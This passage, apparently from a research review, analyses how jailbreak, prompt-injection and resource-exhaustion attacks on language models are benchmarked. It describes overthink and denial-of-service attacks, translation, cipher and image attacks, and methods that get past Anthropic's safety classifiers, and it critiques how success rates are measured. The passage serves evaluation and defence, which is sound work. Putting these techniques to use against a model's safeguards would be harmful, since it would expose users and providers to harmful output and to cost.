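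A criminal may not need a jailbreak. Dolly, an open model from 2023, answered about 86% of the forbidden questions in tests by Shen and colleagues without one. Someone who wants a convincing scam email can choose a model with weak safeguards, but someone who needs a frontier model's abilities has to get past stronger safeguards. Criminals' techniques therefore probably vary with their goals, and neither hobbyists nor bounty hunters reliably represent all criminals.

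### Which differences from the research literature hold up

Human attackers use optimised strings far less than researchers do. Although GCG appears often in the literature, students in the Sapienza challenge pasted ready-made triggers in only 51 of 1,364 conversations. None of the 20 attacks from the bounty programme and the red teams uses an optimised string.

This is partly a selection effect, because neither the students nor the outside experts could run GCG directly on their targets. But Crucible's users could automate their attacks however they liked, and very few did. The difference from the literature therefore looks real, but it is in how often attackers use each technique rather than how well it works, since automated methods had the highest success rates in the Sapienza challenge, on Crucible and in Anthropic's classifier test.

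Human attackers also routinely combine techniques. The students, the people who share prompts, the HackAPrompt contestants and the experts all did this, though they had different targets and reasons to attack. The exact number of techniques per prompt depends on how finely researchers divide the techniques, but selection effects are unlikely to explain why all four groups combine them. Many research papers and benchmarks present attacks one at a time, and the MLCommons taxonomy leaves out prompts with no dominant mechanism.

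The popularity of any single family is much less certain. Role-play and fiction are the most common techniques among the students, and they are prominent in shared prompts and chat logs. But personas appear in only five of the 20 expert attacks, usually alongside a cipher. Contests to attack AI agents reward a different skill, hiding instructions in outside data.

These differences could come from the attackers' skill or from the defences they faced. Role-play is a natural first choice against a chatbot with no extra filters, while ciphers are more useful against a classifier that screens every message. Now that Anthropic's classifiers catch most of the ciphers in the set, the next round of bounty submissions may use quite different techniques.

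## Which attack families are under-sampled, and does it matter?

Human attackers often mix techniques that most benchmarks test one at a time. Several other kinds of attack also get little testing, for reasons different enough to need different remedies.

### Unstudied, unbenchmarked or out of scope

A family is unstudied if researchers have barely looked at it. Iyer and colleagues found no paper in their collection for 106 of their 507 leaves, including one for messages hidden inside sound files. Their collection misses many papers, so some of the 106 have probably been studied elsewhere. For the rest, someone has to find out whether the attack works before anyone can build a benchmark for it.

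An attack family is unbenchmarked if papers describe working attacks but the standard tests omit them. Some of these gaps are easy to close by adding the missing prompts to a benchmark without changing anything else. Others require a new kind of measurement, or access to the model that ordinary testers don't have.

An attack family is out of scope if a benchmark's builders excluded it for a stated reason. Maple and colleagues limit their method to single prompts sent to a finished model. They exclude weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering. They sort the remaining attacks into three tiers and use only the top tier for benchmark results, so an attack can be in their taxonomy without affecting a model's score.

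Excluding an attack family from one benchmark does little harm if another covers it. MLCommons, for instance, excludes multi-turn attacks, but several other teams test them. Exclusions become a problem when every benchmark builder has a good reason to leave the same family to someone else.

### Attacks that a content judge can't see

An availability attack makes a model slow, expensive or useless without getting it to write anything harmful. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) traces the idea to "sponge examples" from 2021, inputs that increased energy use and delay by up to 6,000 times in translation services. Current models are vulnerable because they produce text one token at a time, so longer answers take more computing. Reasoning models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which companies often hide from users but still charge for.

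A jailbreak judge checks only for harmful content. If an attack makes the model think for far too long about a harmless question, but the model still answers correctly, the judge will record a safe response. The attack success rate will be zero even though the attack worked.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, tested an attack of this kind. They hid a long but harmless puzzle in text that an application would retrieve, such as a web page. The model worked through the puzzle before answering the user's unrelated question. These are the results for OpenAI's o1 on five sets of questions:

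| Questions | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase | Correct answers, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100%, 100% |
| Current facts (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91%, 95% |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34%, 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56%, 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74%, 72% |

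The widely cited 46× figure comes from the top row. The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens on every set, so most of the difference between 6× and 46× comes from how few reasoning tokens the model normally uses on an easy question. The number of added tokens is a better guide to cost than the multiple.

Accuracy also fell in some cases, from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries and from 100% to 90% for Grok on the short factual questions. But large drops were uncommon, and a user who saw only the answers would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack.

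Newer models did no better. o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens on the current-facts questions, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

On the short factual questions, the attack added 2,790 tokens per question for GPT-5, which cost only about 2.8 cents at $10 per million tokens. But an attacker needs to plant the text just once, and a company would lose about $28 if a thousand of its users' questions drew on the poisoned page, or $28,000 if a million did.

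Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open safety filters, and none flagged the puzzle, which contains nothing dangerous. Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked much better, reducing reasoning from about six times the normal level to at most 1.5 times. But it also lowered accuracy on that test from 60% to between 40% and 50%.

### From a larger bill to a server that stops

Attacks that make a model write very long answers can do damage beyond raising bills. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for short prompts that draw the longest possible answers from a model, using only the length of each answer as feedback. Finding a prompt that drew more than 4,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $0.10.

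They then attacked their own 16-processor server at five requests per minute. Users waited up to 100 times longer for a response, and the server's output fell to as little as 1% of normal. On a smaller server with four consumer graphics cards, memory ran out after about 80 malicious prompts and many requests failed.

A large provider has far more than 16 processors, so these results don't show that someone could take down a major chatbot with five requests per minute. Li and colleagues measured answer length on commercial services, but not the effect on other customers. Prompts made for one model also transferred poorly to unrelated models, where most answers were under 800 tokens.

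Limiting the length of answers, the obvious defence, barely worked on the small server. A limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and only a limit of 128 kept the service stable, which is too short for many ordinary questions. A fairer queue, which sent each request to the back of the line after a fixed number of tokens, worked better. It prevented one endless answer from holding up everyone else, but people with legitimately long requests had to wait longer.

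Agents give an attacker more opportunities, because one task can involve many steps. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that uses an agent's tools to draw it into long chains of tool calls. Mistral-Large's token use rose 658-fold, from 87 to 57,255 tokens per task, and the smallest increase in the main results was about 65-fold. The agents still completed their tasks nearly as often as usual. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 96.2% of the time under attack and 98.1% without it.

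### Irrelevant sentences and wrong answers

Iyer and colleagues' service disruption category also includes attacks that make a model less accurate. Their main example comes from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, in which Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added one of three irrelevant sentences to maths problems, such as a remark about how much cats sleep. They reported that errors tripled.

DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% on 225 problems, or from about three problems to ten. The higher figure counts a problem if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single try, three independent tries with no added sentence would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The results for each sentence alone are safer to use. The most effective sentence doubled R1's error rate, another raised it by 70%, and the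 third had no effect.

There is better evidence that these sentences waste computation. R1's answer was more than twice as long as usual in 16.2% of cases, and o1's was in 9.9%.

### Is there really no availability benchmark?

At least two public benchmarks covered service disruption by January 2026, although Iyer and colleagues report that none does. Their claim is true of the six benchmarks they audited.

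*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tests whether ordinary requests can make a model write far too much. It uses nine kinds of request, including demands for thousands of items and for stories with no end. The main comparison sends 100 prompts of each kind to nine models, four times each, and records how many answers pass 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens.

Their results also show why counting refusals is a poor substitute for counting tokens. GPT-5 and several smaller models sometimes declined a request and then kept writing almost to the 5,000-token limit, explaining the refusal or doing part of the task anyway. A judge that looks for refusals would have counted these responses as successes for the model.

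A reminder to be concise shortened the answers but could make them worse. On ordinary questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer fell from 647 tokens to 51, and its share of fully correct answers from 93.2% to 54.8%. GPT-5 wrote about 30% less and stayed just as accurate.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two attack programs that search for short openings that keep a model writing. The stronger program's openings made Phi-3, a small open model, write an average of 2.7 times as many tokens as its context window holds. In 46% of trials, the model was still writing when it reached the test's limit.

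So availability benchmarks exist, but they are narrow. Feiglin and colleagues leave out agents, retrieved documents, images and conversations, although the largest increases reported so far come from agents. Their benchmark also counts tokens without measuring how long other users wait. The March 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* lists both benchmarks and concludes that the field still largely lacks a unified way to evaluate these attacks.

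Iyer and colleagues say a fuller benchmark would record the tokens, time and money each request uses, and whether the answer was right. It would also state how many requests the attacker can send and how much capacity the defender has. Without those last two figures, a large provider can't learn much about its own risk from a hundredfold delay on a small server.

### Languages other than English

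A prompt may be in a particular language as part of an attack or simply because the user speaks it. Benchmarks that test either case mostly test the first. StrongREJECT includes translation into rare languages, while the MLCommons method excludes switching between languages.

In the tests by Chu and colleagues, models answered fewer questions in Zulu (30%) than in plain form (42%), perhaps because some of the models understood Zulu poorly. But the Prompt-Guard filter caught almost none of the translations.

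Newer models seem to resist translation attacks better, but the attacks still succeeded 13% to 28% of the time on the four models from 2025 that Xu and colleagues tested. That is a high success rate for an attack that needs only a translation program.

These results provide little evidence about attacks by people who write in their own language. A model that refuses a plain request translated into Zulu could still fail when a Zulu speaker uses role-play, persuasion or a long conversation in Zulu. The students in the Sapienza challenge attacked a model mostly in Italian, but nobody tried the same attacks in English for comparison.

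Testing attacks properly across languages takes a lot of work. The MLCommons benchmark applies twelve attacks to 264 requests on eight models, which makes 25,344 responses. Ten languages would need more than 250,000, and someone would have to check the judge against human labels in each language. A developer with many users in one country could start with that country's language and the three or four attacks that work best in English.

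### Images and sound

Researchers have studied image attacks a great deal, but benchmarks cover them only lightly. The largest catch-all leaf in the taxonomy from Iyer and colleagues holds 126 distinct attacks that alter images. Of the six benchmarks in the audit, only HarmBench includes image attacks, with two methods and 110 harmful requests to use with them.

The most direct comparison between pictures and text comes from slowdown attacks, which make a model reason for longer. Kumar and colleagues added distracting details to 15 pictures and asked simple questions about them. GPT-5's reasoning grew by 2.2 times, Kimi K2.6's by 2.7 times and Claude Sonnet 5's by 1.5 times. With puzzles hidden in text, GPT-5's reasoning grew by 5 to 28 times, depending on the questions and how the researchers wrote the puzzle. This isn't a clean comparison because the questions and distractions were different,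 and 15 pictures is a very small sample.

Feiglin and colleagues cite three stronger image attacks, which altered a picture so that the model kept writing, making its answers about 8 to 30 times as long. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (September 2026) changes the picture and the text together. It records answer length, delay and estimated energy use, none of which a content judge measures.

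Delay could matter most for machines that move. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) shows that text placed in a robot's surroundings can slow the model that controls it. The text has to contain something that seems to need careful thought, since random text doesn't reliably slow the model.

Audio is tested less than images. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui et al., 2025) cites audio jailbreaks that imitate emotion to bypass a model's safeguards, but none of the six audited benchmarks includes audio. This gap matters more for a company that runs a voice assistant than for one that runs a text chatbot. A useful experiment would be to send the same request as text, inside an image and as speech, and compare the rates of harmful answers. MLCommons plans to extend its taxonomy to requests that pair text with an image, which would supply part of that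 comparison.

### Combined attacks

Of the 507 leaves in the taxonomy from Iyer and colleagues, two are for attacks that combine techniques, with hybrid attacks under jailbreaking and composite attacks under prompt injection. This count overstates the neglect, because many attacks in other leaves also mix techniques but each could have only one label. Still, Mao and colleagues found that earlier surveys lacked a clear way to classify hybrids, even though modern jailbreaks increasingly reuse and combine the same parts.

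To find out whether a combination is worth testing separately, a tester can compare it with its parts on the same requests:

Gain from combining = share of requests broken by the combination − share broken by at least one part alone

In the 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues on Claude v1.3, the gain from combining three techniques was at least 4 of 32 requests (21 − 17), or 12.5 percentage points. The combination did better even though it had only one try at each request, while the separate techniques had three in total.

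More recent evidence is less direct. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ReNeLLM, which adds rewording to a wrapper, succeeded about twice as often as a plain code wrapper on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, so adding a technique doesn't help on every model. The two attacks also used different wrappers, so the rewording may not explain the whole difference.

The robot study compares a combination with its parts more directly, but it measures delay instead of harmful text. Single sentences slowed the model moderately, while prompts that combined a numerical problem, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a formatting requirement slowed it much more.

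Nobody can test every combination of attacks. Twelve attacks make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, even ignoring order. The human experts who attacked Anthropic's models mostly paired ciphers with the same few other techniques, so a benchmark could test those pairings and skip most of the rest.

### Two gaps that depend on access

Attackers can also use injected text to draw out harmful content instead of an unwanted action. They only need to place the text where the model will read it, so the gap matters most for search assistants and other products that show strangers' material to the public.

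Manipulating a model's internals requires access to its parameters or control over how it generates text, which customers of a closed model don't have. Under-sampling these attacks matters for open-weight models and the companies that host them, because the attacks can be very effective. Iyer and colleagues cite one method that succeeded on 96% of AdvBench's harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG.

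### Could light testing be the right amount?

An attack family may get few tests because few people use it, because testing it takes a lot of resources, or because it does little harm in most products. All three explanations are somewhat plausible for availability attacks.

The evidence of damage comes from experiments, not from recorded attacks on real services. We can't tell from records of human attackers how common these attacks are, because contests and bounty programmes mostly reward harmful text, leaked secrets or unwanted actions, so participants have little reason to slow a model down. Someone who wants to cause an outage might also find it easier to flood the service with ordinary traffic.

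The tests are also awkward to run. Measuring the effect on other users means overloading a server, which a tester can't responsibly do to a public service. Kumar and colleagues measured only tokens, but still kept their samples small to limit the cost and the load on providers. They didn't run their strongest attack at full scale because it was too expensive.

Many deployments also have little to lose from these attacks. A person with a flat monthly subscription doesn't pay for extra tokens, and a company that answers a few thousand questions a day from its own documents has little exposure to poisoned web pages. The attacks matter more to a company that pays per token for agents that read the open web, or to one that runs its own model on a few processors.

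But an attack family's priority depends on the product, so a benchmark's designers can't settle it by leaving the family out. Success rates are also a poor basis for setting priorities. Wu and colleagues warn that methods built to maximise attack success may keep sampling the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit. Estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success would be more useful to a buyer, even if all three are guesses.

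| Gap | Type | Strength of the evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing a model or raising its costs | Studied; two narrow benchmarks, but missing from the six audited | Strong for extra computing; moderate for outages on small servers; weak for large providers |
| Irrelevant text that causes errors | Studied; missing from the six audited | Weak, because the error rates are low and the main comparison gives the attack extra chances |
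| Languages other than English | Translation attacks partly benchmarked; language switching out of scope for MLCommons | Moderate for translation; weak for other attacks written in a user's own language |
| Images | Heavily studied, lightly benchmarked; out of scope for MLCommons version 1.0 | Moderate for slowdown; no clean comparison with text |
| Sound | Studied; missing from the six audited | Weak |
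| Combined techniques | Common among human attackers; out of scope for MLCommons when no technique dominates | Moderate, but the cleanest experiment on harmful text dates from 2023 |
| Injected text that seeks harmful content | Missing from the six audited; included in a 2025 public competition | Moderate, for products that read outside data |
| Manipulation of a model's internals | Studied; missing from the six audited; out of scope for MLCommons | Strong for open-weight models; little relevance to customers of closed ones |

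## How far can published success rates be generalised?

A benchmark that leaves out some attack families can still give a useful score for the ones it includes, but that score is not the model's general failure rate. The same model could score very differently with another mix of attacks, more tries or a different judge.

### The mix of attacks

An overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates for each family:

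Overall rate = sum, over all families, of (family's share of the tests × family's success rate)

In the MLCommons results from Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and the least successful category did so 12.0% of the time. If a benchmark contained only these two categories and 90% of its tests were role-play, its overall rate would be 33.3% (0.9 × 35.7% + 0.1 × 12.0%). If only 10% were role-play, the rate would be 14.4%, less than half as high, even though the attacks and models were the same.

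The mix can also change which model looks safer. Here are two imaginary models:

| Model | Role-play | Encoding | Overall, 80% role-play | Overall, 20% role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 33% | 12% |
| B | 15% | 25% | 17% | 23% |

The two models tie when role-play makes up about 44% of the tests. Model B is the better choice for a company whose users mostly copy role-play prompts, and Model A for one whose users mostly use ciphers. An attacker who can choose will use the family that works best, which is role-play on Model A (40% success) and encoding on Model B (25%).

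The same attack can score very differently on different models. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attacks on models from 2023 and 2024. GPTFuzzer, which alters human-written templates, scored 36.7% on GPT-4 Turbo and 0.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR, which rewrites the prompt after each refusal, scored 14.7% and 13.9% on the same two models. Claude would therefore look more than 50 times safer than GPT-4 Turbo in a test that used only GPTFuzzer, but about equally safe in one that used only PAIR.

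A model that fails less often against every attack family will have the lower overall failure rate whenever both models face the same mix of attacks, but it can have the higher rate if the mixes differ. Suppose Model C fails 30% of the time against role-play and 10% against encoding, while Model D fails 35% and 12% of the time. If C's developer tests with 90% role-play and 10% encoding, and D's developer does the reverse, C's overall failure rate will be 28% and D's about 14%.

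The same formula limits how much untested families could change the overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails 18.65% of the time on the families in a benchmark, and 20% of the attacks it will face belong to other families. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 14.9%, if those attacks never work, to 34.9%, if they always do. Running more tests on the included families won't narrow that range.

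Averages over models have the same weakness. MLCommons reported an average resilience gap of 19.8 points for text models in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure, so much of the drop may come from the larger models in the new test.

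### Rates that measure different things

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. They argue that a comparison of two rates is sound if both estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would be unsound, but jailbreak researchers often make comparisons of this kind.

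Generation Exploitation is an attack that changes the settings that control a model's randomness and leaves the request as it is. Its developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But the Generation Exploitation figure came from selecting among 392 responses to each request (eight at each of 49 settings), while the GCG figure came from a single response to each.

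Chouldechova and colleagues reran the settings with 100 requests on two Llama 2 models. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the amount of randomness. Extra randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that previously had almost none, and a small chance is often enough over 49 tries. The attack's advantage therefore came from combining randomness with many tries.

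Chouldechova and colleagues also question the comparisons in *JailbreakRadar*. By their account, Chu and colleagues tried each attack about 50 times per request but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at very high randomness, at least one response succeeded for 83% of them, compared with the published single-try rate of 31%. The strongest attack in *JailbreakRadar* reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

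The two studies used different judges, and few products run at such high randomness, so this doesn't show that the attacks are useless. But some of the difference between the plain and attacked rates in *JailbreakRadar* probably comes from the attacked requests getting more tries. A fair baseline would send the plain request as many times as the attacked one.

Testing more requests wouldn't fix such a comparison. Huang and colleagues estimate that with 200 requests, chance alone leaves an uncertainty range about six points wide on average, while the gap between one try and 50 tries in the Llama 2 example is 52 points.

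### Selection in both directions

Researchers have little reason to publish an attack that failed, so the literature mostly contains attacks that worked on the models of the time. This is one reason Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce the published rates. Another is that a prompt optimised against one model may not work on others. Researchers also define success differently. Some count any response that doesn't explicitly refuse, while others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful goal.

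Choosing the most successful settings can inflate a rate further. Maple and colleagues chose each attack's settings this way from about 45 responses per setting (15 requests on three models), so few that luck could affect which setting scored best. If ten settings all had a true success rate of 30%, the best of them would typically score about 40% in a test of that size. MLCommons avoids most of this inflation by measuring the chosen settings on 264 different requests. The inflation can remain when researchers report a setting's success rate on the same requests they used to choose it.

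MLCommons replaced any attacked prompt that came out invalid or incomplete with one from a different attack in the same category. This makes sense for testing the model, but the results exclude some failed attempts that a real attacker would have.

Some published successes involve requests that are barely harmful. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were fine to answer.

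Other choices make the published rate too low. The MLCommons benchmark sends each attacked prompt once and doesn't adapt it to the model's answer, so its results are a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. It also uses only known kinds of attack, which developers may have trained their models to resist.

Reporting only an attack's best setting can also understate how many requests the attack can break. If two settings each break 50 of 100 requests, an attacker who tries both could break anywhere from 50 to 100, depending on how much the two sets overlap, but the best single setting scores 50% regardless. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports that, for both PAIR and an attack that teaches the model a made-up code, other settings broke requests that the best one had missed. A developer who fixed only the reported version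 could leave those requests exposed.

A published rate is therefore probably too high for someone who copies one old prompt into a new model, and too low for someone with time and several methods. Whether to adjust it down or up depends on which attacker the reader has in mind.

### Judges make different mistakes with different attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes affect the measured rate:

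Measured rate = share of violations caught × true rate + share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

In one example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model appears 14 points worse, even though the models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

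Maple and colleagues tested the MLCommons judge on 859 calibration responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. They don't put these figures into the formula, but if both error rates held throughout the benchmark, even models that never gave an unsafe response would have a measured violation rate of 37.9%, and any real violations would raise it. The measured rate under attack was 18.65%, for which the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −42%.

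The judge's error rates must therefore have differed between the benchmark and the calibration data. If the judge still caught 83.6% of violations, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 18.65% of the safe responses, which is less than half its rate on the calibration data.

The calibration and benchmark responses had different sources. The calibration data came from 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models, and included no examples of two attacks that MLCommons added later. The benchmark's safe responses may also have been easier to judge, which would lower the judge's error rate even if it treated each kind of response the same way. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 2% of plain refusals and 60% of other safe responses, its overall error rate on safe responses will be about 38% when plain refusals make up 38% of them, and about 14% when they make up 80%.

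The true rate of violations under attack is quite uncertain because it depends on how often the judge wrongly flagged safe responses. Assuming the judge caught 83.6% of violations in the benchmark, the true rate would be about 17% if it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses and about 5% if it wrongly flagged 15%.

Judge errors could also distort the comparison between attack families. In this invented example, both families have the same true success rate:

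| Family | True rate | Violations caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20% | 90% | 22% | 35.6% |
| Encoding | 20% | 50% | 2.5% | 12.0% |

These errors would produce almost exactly the gap MLCommons found between role-play and the least successful category. There's no evidence that this happened, and role-play has also worked well in other studies. But Maple and colleagues report only overall error rates, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is real.

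Better evidence that errors depend on the attack comes from Huang and colleagues. They collected answers that had failed in recognisable ways and measured how often different judges counted them as successes:

| Kind of failed answer | Keyword check | HarmBench's judge | StrongREJECT's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then refuses | 7.7% | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Gives only general advice | 35.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% |
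| Rephrases the request | 87.6% | 63.6% | 16.5% |
| Produces garbled text | 74.2% | 36.3% | 11.4% |
| Misunderstands the request | 72.7% | 22.2% | 38.8% |

The keyword check looks only for stock refusal phrases. The rates are approximate because a language model sorted the failures into types, and a few of the answers did contain some harmful information.

Different attacks tend to fail in different ways. When an attacker translates a request into a rare language, the answer often drifts from the original question. The DRA attack, which makes the model piece together a disguised request, often leads the model to repeat the request instead of answering it. A judge that counts these failures as successes will overstate how well those attacks work. Judges can also understate PAIR's success, because the answers it produces often come with safety warnings and an educational tone that can make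 harmful content look harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues show what this can do to a ranking. These are the average success rates for three attacks on the same three models:

| Attack | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-language translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

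Of the study's eight attacks, translation ranks first under the keyword check and the classifier but last under the language model, which ranks persuasion first. The language model scores translation much lower than the classifier does but two other attacks much higher, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient. Either at least some of the rates are wrong or the judges define success differently. Nobody checked the judges against human labels for each attack, so we can't tell which judge to trust.

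Even with a single judge, the measured success rate can depend on how the harmful behaviour is described. Hong and colleagues gave a judge the same answers again with a different description of the behaviour to look for, and the rate changed.

### Should an empty answer count?

Many researchers have used judges that count answers with no useful content as successes. Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 jailbreak methods from 2022 onwards. Most of the papers took harmful requests from AdvBench, and many judged success at least partly by checking for refusal phrases. Huang and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using this combination because matching earlier papers makes comparison easier. Reusing it also carries the old errors into new results.

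Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that a jailbreak should count only as far as it produces useful harmful information. They found that existing judges greatly overstated success compared with human reviewers. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, uses requests that call for specific information and scores each answer from 0 to 1:

Score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

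Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and the specificity and convincingness ratings run from 1 to 5. An answer that doesn't refuse but is rated 1 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0. One rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.5. A keyword check would count both as full successes if neither contained a refusal phrase.

Usefulness is a good standard for requests about weapons or hacking, where the harm depends on whether the instructions work. It suits other hazards less well, because a hateful message, for example, can do harm without giving practical help. The MLCommons judge therefore gives each response two scores, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving practical help. For nine of the eleven hazards, the top score on either counts as a violation.

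This definition is reasonable, but it lets MLCommons count an answer that endorses violence without explaining how to commit it, while StrongREJECT would give the same answer little credit for specificity. Acceptability and practical help are also hard to score consistently. When nine people reviewed 40 responses, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but 0.54 for acceptability and 0.63 for practical help.

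For each of their 200 requests, Huang and colleagues wrote a checklist of the details a useful answer would contain, about four on average. An attack's score is the average share of those details that its answers include. The best of the ten attacks scored about 30%, although some of them were previously claimed to succeed more than 90% of the time.

Only part of the drop from 90% to 30% is due to false successes in the earlier work. An attack that draws out half the details for every request scores 50% on the checklists, but a yes-or-no judge could give it anything from 0% to 100%. Huang and colleagues also rewrote most of the requests and removed ones that models would answer without an attack. The top attack, AutoDAN, needs access to a model's parameters, so its score comes from only two Llama models, on which it scored 16.6% and 42.4%. The result is good evidence that many answers lack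 important details, but it doesn't provide a factor for correcting old success rates.

A single success rate also doesn't show how much an attack's success varies between requests, which affects how much extra attempts would help. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 jailbreak benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 used only success rate to evaluate attacks. They recommend also measuring variation between requests, the attack's cost and how well it transfers to other models.

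### What a jailbroken model can still do

Souly and colleagues also found that attacks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. A successful attack may therefore be of little use to the attacker, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* shows that the loss of capability depends heavily on the model and the type of attack.

The Anthropic researchers tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They report the loss in accuracy as a share of normal accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the one that worked best, as a careful attacker might.

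The average loss was 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% on Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, but these averages hide large differences between types of attack:

- Attacks such as role-play and prompt injection were costly on Haiku 4.5, but their cost fell to single digits on Sonnet 4 and stayed there on the more capable models.
- GCG's strings cost almost nothing on any of the models.
- Complex ciphers cost weaker models a great deal, and the loss shrank more slowly as models improved.

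Attacks that added more text to the prompt generally caused larger losses, among both ciphers and other attacks.

An attacker facing a protected product needs an attack that gets past its classifiers and leaves the model able to help. The researchers measured both on the three models that Anthropic had protected in this way:

| Attack | Got past the classifier | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search | 92% to 100% | Under 5% |
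| An injection aimed at the classifier | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
| Complex ciphers, such as one based on Fibonacci numbers | 52% to 92% | About a third |

On some models, the best cipher has nearly as high an evasion rate as the automated search, but that rate alone overstates the cipher's danger because the model is much less capable when the attacker uses it.

The loss in performance also depends on the task. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agent task, several of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training by an average of 40%. An attack that works well for looking up facts may therefore be much less useful for a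 long project. Multiple-choice questions may also hide some of the loss, since a model can pick the right option without being able to work out every step.

Results from older or weaker models can still falsely reassure developers, because the researchers expect future models to keep even more of their abilities when jailbroken. They recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks weakening a model when arguing that it is safe to release.

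## How can coverage be measured and widened?

A success rate describes only the attacks tested, so testers need a sound way to choose attacks and some idea of which ones they left out. They can choose from a taxonomy, rebuild new attacks as researchers publish them, or have a program search for attacks that differ from one another. Working out what is still missing is harder, but testers can estimate it statistically or test a defence on attacks that its builders deliberately set aside.

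### Choosing attacks from a taxonomy

Testers sample from a taxonomy by stating which attacks are in scope, including at least one working attack from each of those categories, reporting success rates by category and listing what is missing. Maple and colleagues also recommend building several variants of a mechanism when one version would not represent it well.

If an attack fails on every model, the models may be well defended, or the testers may have built the attack wrongly. Running it on a model known to be vulnerable to it helps to tell which. MLCommons does something similar in the trial runs it uses to choose each attack's settings, where both people and language models judge the answers.

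Only Tier 1 of the MLCommons taxonomy counts towards published results. Maple and colleagues choose its mechanisms for breadth across the attack families, support in the literature and quality of implementation. Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later releases. This keeps the score fairly stable while researchers try out less established attacks, but a new attack may be left out of Tier 1 until people have written enough about it. The taxonomy has a faster route in for attacks that quickly become prominent through press coverage, use by practitioners or interest from standards bodies, but this doesn't help with attacks that bounty hunters report privately.

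Maple and colleagues say that representative coverage in principle needs at least one attack from every leaf, but version 1.0 guarantees only one per category. Because a category may have no second attack, the judge's trouble with a single attack removed a whole category from the results.

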